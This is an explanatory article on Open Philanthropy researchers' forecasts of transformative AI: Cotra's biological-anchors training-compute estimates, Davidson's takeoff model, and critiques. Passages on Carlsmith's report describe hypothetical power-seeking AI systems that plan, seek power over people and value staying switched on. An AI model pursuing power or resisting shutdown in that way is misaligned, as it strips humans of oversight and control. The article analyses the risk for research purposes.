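# Open Philanthropy researchers' forecasts of transformative and power-seeking AI

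## What Open Philanthropy wanted to forecast, and the ideas its models share

Between 2020 and 2023, three researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, published long reports with numerical forecasts about very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train it. Tom Davidson estimated how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of the world's mental work to doing all of it. Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 caused by people losing control of such systems. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, judged that Cotra's report had probably been a major influence on people working on AI safety, though few of them were likely to have read all 200 or so pages.

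Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had begun its work on AI safety in 2015.

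### Why a grantmaker wanted dates

The forecasting started with a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, when he needed to explain why AI was about to become one of its main priorities. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The year 2036 recurs in later forecasts only because it is 20 years after 2016, and Cotra called it a little arbitrary.

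Karnofsky was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would arrive at at least 1%. People tend to repeat the claim as a flat 10%.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his evidence was thin. In the survey of AI researchers he found most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. He gave the surveys little weight because he thought respondents had mostly answered without much thought. He relied much more on long conversations with three friends in machine learning: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. The three had been listing the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not seem especially long, and nothing on it clearly required many major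 breakthroughs. This is some evidence, but it amounts to the judgment of a few friends early in their research careers. Outsiders could not read the discussions, and Karnofsky did not expect his post to persuade anyone who had not taken part in them.

It still mattered a lot inside the organisation. Open Philanthropy compares causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Tractability had been the obstacle for AI, since work on a technology many decades away could easily achieve nothing. Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that 20 years counts as urgent for a philanthropist, because grants that build up a research field take about that long to produce results. If he had thought the 20-year chance was negligible, AI would have stayed on the list of causes, but with a lower priority and less of the senior staff's time.

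By 2018 Open Philanthropy was planning a large expansion of its giving and had to decide which causes to fund. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra recalled that the timing of AI was about the most urgent of the factual questions that could affect the budget. Her colleagues wanted a firmer basis for answering it than deference to Karnofsky's earlier conversations.

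In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra explained how the timing of transformative AI would affect Open Philanthropy's grants. If there was a good case for a chance in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk. It could also make specific bets, because it could guess which institutions would build the systems and roughly what designs they would use. If the plausible window were 40 to 80 years out, the people worth talking to would be the parents of future AI researchers, and the sensible grants would look quite different. She mentioned working with high school students, and broad education that takes a generation to have an effect.

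### Compute, and why the models count it

All this work uses a common unit, the FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures a total amount of computation ("compute" for short), and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine performs it. The two are easy to confuse, but they are as different as litres and litres per second.

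Developers make a modern AI system by training it. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. For example, a speech-recognition model processes a clip, predicts the words, receives the right answer and adjusts its internal wiring, millions of times. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes, and running compute is the FLOP the finished model needs each time somebody uses it. Larger models need more of both.

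An older line of forecasts went wrong by considering only the cost of running the program. Cotra's central estimate is that the human brain does something like 10^15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). A computer that fast could run the brain's "program" at normal speed, if anyone had the program. In the 1990s, forecasters in the tradition of Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky asked when such a computer would cost $1,000 or $10,000, and expected human-level AI at about that point, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that this left out the cost of finding the program. Training is how the program is found, and her report adds an estimate of what that would cost.

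One reason to measure progress in compute is convenience, as Epoch AI admits, because compute has a standard unit while ideas and data, which also matter, do not. A better reason is that researchers proposed many of today's successful methods decades ago, but these only became competitive once there was enough compute to run them at scale.

The other support comes from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a training run and how well the resulting model performs. Researchers train a series of models from small to large, plot the error rate of each, and find a curve smooth enough to extend to models nobody has built yet. Forecasters can use similar curves to estimate how much training data a model of a given size will need. The curves do not show how low the error rate must be before a model can do a scientist's job, which is a large part of why Cotra used the human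 brain as a yardstick.

Training methods also improve (algorithmic progress), so the same result takes fewer FLOP each year. Epoch AI cites a study of image-recognition systems that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, and compares this with a 10-billion-fold rise in compute since 2010. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) combines both kinds of improvement into "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software.

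For example, suppose a company in 2025 spends five times as much on its largest training run as it did in 2020, and its new chips deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar. It gets 5 × 2 = 10 times the physical compute. If each FLOP with 2025 software also achieves as much as ten FLOP did with 2020 software, effective compute has grown 10 × 10 = 100 times, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra's report instead treats better algorithms as reducing the compute that training requires, and the arithmetic comes out the same.

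Effective compute is the right measure only if some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train the AI in question with the ideas of 2020. This is a substantial assumption, and Davidson makes it explicitly. In his framework, powerful AI comes from improving and scaling up current methods, and new ideas only reduce the compute needed. If powerful AI instead requires an insight that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, the number the models estimate does not exist. Davidson also does not model data and training environments as separate inputs.

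### What the probabilities mean

The probabilities in these reports are subjective, because nobody can count how often transformative AI arrives by 2036 across many similar worlds. Each one expresses how strongly a person believes something after weighing the evidence. A probability distribution spreads that belief over all the possible answers. For example, a forecaster might put 15% on the years before 2036, 35% on 2036 to 2055, 30% on the rest of the century, and 20% on later or never. Her median is 2055, because half of her probability falls on each side of it.

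A median is not necessarily the most likely year, and it is not a deadline. A second forecaster could have the same 2055 median but give only a 2% probability to the years before 2036. For Open Philanthropy's purposes, the two forecasts would be very different, because the case for urgency rested on the probability given to those early years.

Cotra thought that people's beliefs about timing were too concentrated in two camps. One expected human-level AI very soon, and the other thought current methods would never get there and put it something like 70 years away. Given how little anyone knew, she wanted a wide probability distribution with a single peak. She said in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were still very much in flux, and Carlsmith (2021) likewise called his overall estimate "highly-unstable" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*.

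A model's results can also differ from its author's beliefs. Davidson printed one table of his simulation's results and another of his personal probabilities, which he reached by adjusting those results by eye for things the simulation ignores. A reference to "Davidson's estimate" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the table.

### Three milestones

The three authors also forecast different events. Cotra forecasts transformative AI, but defines it more narrowly than Karnofsky did in 2016. His definition could be met in several ways, including by AI that could do the work behind more than half of the world's wages at about the cost of human labour. Cotra told Filan that she meant AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy for its arrival, she used the date when a developer could afford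 the compute to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies were at work.

Davidson counts cognitive tasks, meaning anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, and weights each by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. He distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which also requires enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone now doing the task. If a model could do any accountant's job but there were only enough chips to run a thousand copies, it could perform accountancy but not automate it. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

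Carlsmith wanted to forecast danger, so economic output mattered less to him. His "APS systems" have advanced capabilities (A), meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or scientific research. They also plan in pursuit of objectives (P) and have strategic awareness (S), meaning they understand the world well enough to work out what gaining power over people would get them. He avoided the term "transformative AI" because a transformation on that scale was the outcome he was trying to predict, and "AGI" because people use it for too many different things.

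| Author | Milestone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI, dated by when training it becomes affordable | Whether the data and know-how exist, and whether anyone trains it |
| Davidson | AI that could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks | Whether organisations have in fact handed the tasks over |
| Carlsmith | APS systems being possible and financially feasible to build | Whether anyone wants to build or deploy them |

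Suppose AI systems learn to read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advances at the pace of a new industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave almost this example of AI that would be transformative while lacking many human abilities. Davidson's milestone might still be years away, because these systems could be useless at negotiating a contract or teaching a class. They also wouldn't be APS systems if they only answered questions and didn't understand how power could be useful. Conversely, a single system that outclassed every human hacker, made plans and understood the value of staying switched on would meet Carlsmith's definition even if the economy kept growing at its usual 3%. He deliberately made the definition broad enough to include systems that might not be very threatening on their own.

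A model that is affordable to train has not necessarily been built or deployed. Suppose the richest AI developer could first pay for Cotra's training run in 2040. It might still lack suitable data, environments for the model to practise in, or the willingness to spend the money, and after training it would need customers willing to reorganise their work. The transformation could therefore come well after 2040, or it could come earlier if many specialised systems together changed the economy before any single model could. Cotra raised both possibilities with Filan and thought the resulting error was smaller than the uncertainty already in her model. Carlsmith addresses the gap with separate steps in his argument for whether people can build APS systems, whether they have strong incentives to, and what happens after deployment.

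### How the reports fit together

The reports draw on each other and on other Open Philanthropy studies. Cotra built on Carlsmith's earlier report on how much computation the brain performs. Davidson's takeoff model extends Cotra's framework and uses her distribution for how much compute training would require. Carlsmith based his probability that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 partly on Cotra's work and on studies by Davidson and another colleague, David Roodman. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. If Cotra's estimate of the training requirement is badly off, Davidson's dates will be off too, and Carlsmith's feasibility estimate will be less reliable.

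The growth studies used economics to approach the subject. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model of the growth of human society to 12,000 years of data, and it implied that growth would explode within a couple of decades. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, tested that idea against standard growth theory, partly to see whether economics gave a reason to reject Cotra's forecast. If the world economy were sure to keep growing at about 3% a year until 2100, transformative AI in her sense could not arrive this century. Davidson found no reason to reject her forecast, and gave at least a 10% chance that AI would drive annual growth of 30% before 2100. These studies were not official positions of Open Philanthropy, which said in 2024 that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed.

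Most people who know these arguments probably learned of them through Karnofsky. In 2021 he condensed hundreds of pages of the technical reports into four posts on his blog, Cold Takes, as part of a series arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. The posts introduced another milestone, PASTA, his term for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called Cotra's method the best available for estimating when transformative AI would come. He warned, however, that it was less trustworthy than climate modelling, which is just as complex but has had decades of work from many experts.

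## Cotra's biological anchors: when training transformative AI becomes affordable

Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then projected when somebody could afford to train one as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow. She made the first estimate by comparing the model with the human brain.

### Six ways to use a brain as a yardstick

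The simplest comparison is with the computation one human brain performs while growing up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft and cost roughly $1 million to train.

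She thought this was far too low because AI systems needed much more experience than people did. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She raised the estimate a thousandfold, then raised it again, to about 10^28, because companies would probably have built a transformative model already if training one were that cheap.

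The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by every animal's nervous system since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra uses a nematode worm, at about 10^4 FLOP per second, as the average ancestor. She assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds of evolution.

Later accounts disagree about this number. Epoch AI's summary also gives 10^41, but Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives 10^45, ten thousand times the figure in Cotra's report.

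Cotra relied most on three anchors that use the brain to set the size of the model. She assumes that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second, or three to four words of text. If the model resembled existing neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Scaling laws then suggest about 22 trillion data points, and the training cost follows:

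training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how much thinking the model must do before it gets one data point of feedback. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback after about a second. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 10^16 × 32 × (2.2 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra multiplied probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for short horizons was 10^31 FLOP.

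Cotra was most uncertain about horizon length. Quick feedback might be enough for customer service or routine coding. But people can master an unfamiliar skill over months, and evolution may have needed whole lifetimes of feedback to produce that ability. If training also required such long feedback, each data point would last months or years. In one simple model of mixed horizons, Cotra assumed that a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains to the next, and so on. A share of 80% gave an overall horizon of 15 minutes, and 20% gave 4.4 years.

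The genome anchor assumes the same long horizon but a much smaller model, with one parameter for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. Cotra doubted it, partly because a mouse has about as much DNA as a human. The anchor therefore implied that an AI that learned new video games the way an animal might would have cost only about $2 million to train, yet researchers had tried to build systems that learn new games quickly and had not succeeded.

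| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
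| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All six estimates too low | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgment. Epoch AI's summary swaps the report's weights for short and long horizons, giving 15% to short and 20% to long. For the last row, Cotra assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

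Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible there, but could not see a case for 50%. She argued that machine learning already did far better than a rerun of evolution. AlphaStar's training used less computation than she attributed to one second of evolutionary history, so if machine learning did no better than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

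### From FLOP to a date

Cotra projected three trends to estimate when the required compute would become affordable. She expected FLOP per dollar to double about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise sharply until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

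Suppose training takes 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a developer will spend $100 billion. Cotra estimates that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so $100 billion bought 10^28 FLOP, a millionth of the amount needed. If the FLOP a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the FLOP needed over the same period, the gap shrinks by a factor of four every 2.5 years. Closing it takes about ten of these periods, or 25 years, so the training run becomes affordable in about 2045.

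If algorithms improve threefold a year while chips still improve about 1.32-fold a year, the quadrupling happens every year (1.32 × 3 ≈ 4), and the date moves to about 2030.

This example ignores Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms could cut the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000 by 2100. Threefold improvement each year would exceed that within ten years, reaching a factor of 59,000. Under her ceiling, chips alone would have to supply the other factor of 1,000, and the date would return to 2045 unless spending rose. Anyone updating the model therefore has to change the ceiling as well as the rate.

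### The 2020 results and the 2022 revision

Cotra's full calculation gave about an 8% chance that training would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 10% in about 2031 and 50% in about 2052. She preferred to state the median as 2050 because a round number suggests less precision, according to Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten gives 2053 without saying why, though rounding may be the reason. The model's probability was 9.1% for 2031 and 10.6% for 2032, so the usual "10% by 2031" depends on choosing the year just before the probability passed 10%.

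Cotra's own probabilities in 2020 were close to the model's. In August 2022 she updated them to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%), and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040.

The most important reason was that she now required less of a model for it to count as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. She now thought it was enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, then AI that suddenly made their field move ten times faster would put them one year away.

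The lower bar also made short-horizon training more plausible. Cotra had seen little evidence that anyone could cheaply train a model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. But an AI that writes machine-learning code might not need that ability, because there is plenty of code to train on and programmers can test code quickly. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor with a lower training cost, based on scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain.

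She had also underestimated how many FLOP a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times, raised her estimate nearly tenfold. In the example above, this moves the 2045 date about four years earlier.

Some evidence pointed to later dates, though she found it much weaker. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. The Chinchilla study of 2022 also found that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's size, whereas her report had it growing more slowly, so a brain-sized model would need more data. Several readers thought Chinchilla pointed to earlier dates instead, since it showed how to get better models from the same compute. The result makes training more expensive if the model's size is fixed by comparison with the brain, but cheaper if the goal is only to reach a certain level of performance.

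Cotra has since shortened her timelines further. In a later online exchange, she put her dates within a year or two of another forecaster's. A reader calculated that this implied about five times the probability the 2020 model had given, or roughly 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. But the milestone in that exchange was considerably weaker than transformative AI, so part of the change comes from forecasting a different milestone.

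### Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that forecasters can infer very little about one from the amount the other uses. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and thought forecasters could not represent such a change as a reduction in the compute required.

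One of Yudkowsky's challenges, which Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, concerns Go. If better algorithms only halve the compute requirement every three years or so, a decade of progress reduces it by a factor of about 8 to 16. The methods of 2006 should therefore have been enough to play professional-level Go, given 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. Yudkowsky thought this was absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train deep networks.

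The challenge seriously weakens the idea that compute and algorithms are interchangeable across a change of paradigm. It matters less for a forecast that starts from 2020, when the paradigm was already in place, if no comparable change is still needed.

Holden Karnofsky (2021) replied three weeks later in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, saying that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking views that Cotra had disclaimed, both on the route developers would take to transformative AI and on how far an estimate of compute settles the date. He developed this defence in a blog post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that training one enormous model with familiar methods is the brute-force route and that AI will arrive sooner if somebody finds a better one.

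That is a good answer to Yudkowsky, but it concedes much of his point. If 2050 is closer to a latest plausible date than to a best guess, a person's median should be earlier. Cotra did say that her model probably underestimated the chance of transformative AI in the long run, because researchers would find other routes to it. Yet her own median in 2020 was also about 2050, so in practice she was using the model as more than a bound.

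In his retrospective, Alexander gives each side some credit. No new paradigm had overturned the calculation by early 2026, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends. The largest exception was models that use more computation while answering, which arrived around 2024, but he did not consider them paradigm-breaking. Yudkowsky, however, had argued that AI would come before the 2050s even if deep learning turned out to be slow, because people would invent something else. The early date now looks right to Alexander, because deep learning itself has advanced quickly.

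The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had a narrower complaint, that the rest of the model added little to its assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. The stylised example bears this out with Cotra's inputs, but much less with the inputs that the data later supported. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, holding chips at 2020 prices delays the date from 2045 to 2070. If algorithms improve threefold a year with no ceiling, it delays the date only from 2030 to about 2033.

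He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress deserved even less trust. Cotra had written that she had done very little research on it and had spent the least time on it of her four main components.

Other critics objected to the anchors themselves, which are the strangest part of the report. Astral Codex Ten answers that the extremes cancel, so the estimates barely change if you keep only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days. This is a fair claim about the median, but the anchors still determine the spread. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to 29 years at the growth rates in the 2045 example.

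Alexander also treats short horizons as ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes, yet are not transformative. He seems to confuse how long a task takes a person with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model works before training gives it feedback. A model trained mostly on second-by-second feedback could learn to do a day's work if its skills transfer to longer tasks, as the short-horizon anchor assumes.

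### The forecast against the data

By 2026, Cotra's projected trends could be compared with several years of data. Alexander takes his comparison from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements in a 2025 report card on Davidson's later model. Cotra came close on both spending and FLOP per dollar, so she more or less anticipated the data-centre boom. She had not allowed for companies running their training for longer. Her biggest error was on algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured about threefold.

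The forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew about 3.6-fold a year. Over five years, the gap between forecast and actual growth in effective compute compounds to a factor of more than 200.

Her figure came mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which is also the source of the 44-fold efficiency gain that Epoch AI cites. In it, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown trained leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom, on the ImageNet benchmark. The compute required halved about every 16 months over that period.

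Cotra assumed slower progress than that, because large groups of researchers had been optimising directly for ImageNet and nobody could do the same for a transformative task that no model could yet do. She said readers might reasonably adjust the number in either direction.

Her adjustment explains only part of the error. A 16-month halving time means about 1.7-fold progress a year, so using the study's result unchanged would still have left her well short of threefold. Alexander blames the study's choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary by a factor of ten, and that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task compared with those at the frontier of AI.

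Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had identified a related weakness. Cotra entered the halving times for compute prices and algorithmic requirements as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. Ranges would have allowed for much faster progress and so raised the probability of early dates. The model instead gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

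Even the threefold figure is disputed, because researchers disagree on what it measures. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, since better training data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. People also have trouble finding enough individual algorithmic improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues and credits mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, with a gain of two or three times. Five other well-known refinements together give a gain of less than 1.5 times.

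Measuring whole models gives a higher number. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, at the same training compute, and estimates an improvement equivalent to about four times more compute each year. The estimate is based on only a few data points, which range from one to ten.

Cotra needed only the total savings to calculate when training would become affordable, so it did not matter whether they came from data or algorithms. The source matters a lot for extending the trend, because the supply of better data could run out while new algorithmic ideas kept coming, or the other way round, and a single annual multiplier does not separate the two.

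## Davidson's takeoff model: how fast AI goes from partial to full automation

In Cotra's calculation, the pace of progress in chips and algorithms does not depend on what AI can do. But AI that falls well short of transformative could still help to design chips and algorithms, and earn the money for bigger training runs. Davidson added this feedback to her framework. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He estimated its length by dividing the gap between the two, measured in effective compute, by the speed at which developers cross it.

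### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson measures the distance from partial to full automation by the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The range is this wide because his pieces of evidence support different estimates.

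GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and anybody could try both models to get a feel for the difference. Davidson guessed that going from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them might take two jumps of that size, or a factor of 300 × 300 = 90,000, which is about five orders of magnitude.

Brain size suggests a much smaller gap. Among people, a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. If that held far outside the human range, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which seems like plenty. A model with ten times as many parameters also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude.

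This argument wrongly puts intelligence on a single scale. AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so it might do a fifth of the economy's work long before it could do the rest. In his blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson draws a parallel with 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. People may have since automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that came nowhere near automating everything.

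Horizon length could widen the gap too. If feedback every ten seconds is enough to train AI for the first 20% of tasks, but the hardest tasks need a month of thinking for each data point, the difference in horizon alone adds more than five orders of magnitude.

On the other hand, automating part of a job is hard because its tasks depend on each other, and firms usually take decades to reorganize work around a new technology. AI that could take over a fifth of the work within the single year Davidson allows might have to be nearly good enough to take over all of it, which would narrow the gap between partial and full automation. His estimate of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between these guesses.

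### Crossing the gap without help from AI

Developers cross the gap with better software, more FLOP per dollar and more spending. Davidson expects investment to surge once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, a moment he calls "wake up". In his model, worldwide spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, and software quality doubles every 2.2 years. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, then faster as research spending accumulates. Together, these increases come to roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

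Developers can also use a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. In Davidson's toy calculation, this supplies one of the four orders of magnitude and adds no time because it happens alongside the other increases. The remaining three, at 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, take 7.5 years, which he rounds to 8.

If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, the same calculation would give 2.5 years. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by two-thirds, and a very fast takeoff doesn't require a sudden leap in what AI can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

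### What automation adds

If AI takes over a share *x* of all tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so the labour available for each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*). If output on AI's tasks rises by the same factor, so does total output. But developers could run many more AIs than there were people doing that work, which would raise output further, up to a limit set by the tasks that only people can do.

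Davidson takes the limit from a standard model in growth economics. A parameter ρ (rho) controls how far plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another:

smallest increase in output = 1/(1 − *x*)

largest increase in output = 1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. The same formula applies to the yearly rate of research progress, so most of the acceleration comes late.

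The Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI programmed, runs this as a loop. At each step, the size of the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. That determines how fast chips and software improve and the economy grows, and so how large the next training run can be. The model also reserves some tasks for machinery and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold but speed up chip research about a hundredfold.

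With automation switched off, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years, longer than the toy calculation's 8 years because the full model includes more bottlenecks. Automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster, shortening it to 5 years. Davidson and Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the median takeoff was 3 years.

Part of that last drop comes from discarding combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

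| Percentile | Years of takeoff, simulations | Years of takeoff, Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

Both columns assume that full automation arrives by 2100. Davidson's own spread is wider because he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to account for a possible sudden jump in capabilities. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for delays in gathering data and putting AI to use.

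Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to be even shorter. He estimated that human researchers alone were already doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. If there were enough AGIs to multiply the mental labour behind that research more than tenfold, the first doubling might take less than a month. Slow experiments and months-long training runs could delay progress, but his best guess was that the step would take less than a year.

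In Davidson's model, the feedback also makes AGI arrive earlier. His simulations give a median of 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method. He used her distribution of training requirements, but assumed that AGI takes ten times as much compute as transformative AI and lowered from 10% to 4% the chance that even evolution's compute would not be enough.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, help from AI systems short of AGI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two. Davidson also assumed that developers could make up for a smaller training run by running the finished model for longer on each problem, as today's reasoning models do. This brought the best-guess date forward by about another five years. Other changes push the date back, so the net shift isn't simply the sum of these effects.

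### Objections and replies

Davidson admits that the starting point of 20% is arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a single success such as self-driving vehicles could account for it, and 50% too high because the world might already be transformed by then. His median rises from three years to five when he measures from 20% of AI research and development tasks, instead of 20% of the whole economy, to 100% of those tasks.

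Takeoff in this sense also measures what AI could do, and its use in the economy may lag well behind. If developers keep AGI under control, Davidson expects about ten years between AI doing 20% of economic tasks and doing more than 95% of them. Regulation, caution and resistance from workers would slow adoption. He expects much shorter delays inside AI companies, where the feedback that drives his model takes place.

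Answering questions online, Davidson called the model's omission of data costs a significant limitation. He also conceded that he had assumed how investment would grow without modelling whether it would be profitable. If AI companies cannot capture enough of the value they create, they might never raise the money for training runs much above $5 billion. In the model, people also move instantly to new work when AI takes over their tasks. That is unrealistic if AI replaces all truck drivers, but he thought it mattered less in AI research, where he did not expect AI to take over any one job completely.

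Trent Kannegieter made five arguments for later dates in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*. Two concern the limits of AI itself. Good training data might become scarcer as AI-written text fills the internet and publishers withdraw their work, and models with 2020-style designs might never learn to reason abstractly, however much compute they get. Davidson answered that synthetic data could turn out better than random internet text, and that abstraction might come with scale. Kannegieter's evidence on reasoning dates from 2023, when the best program solved 31% of a set of visual puzzles and language models struggled with long multiplication. Current models do far better, but partly because of new training methods, so their progress only partly supports Davidson's answer about scale.

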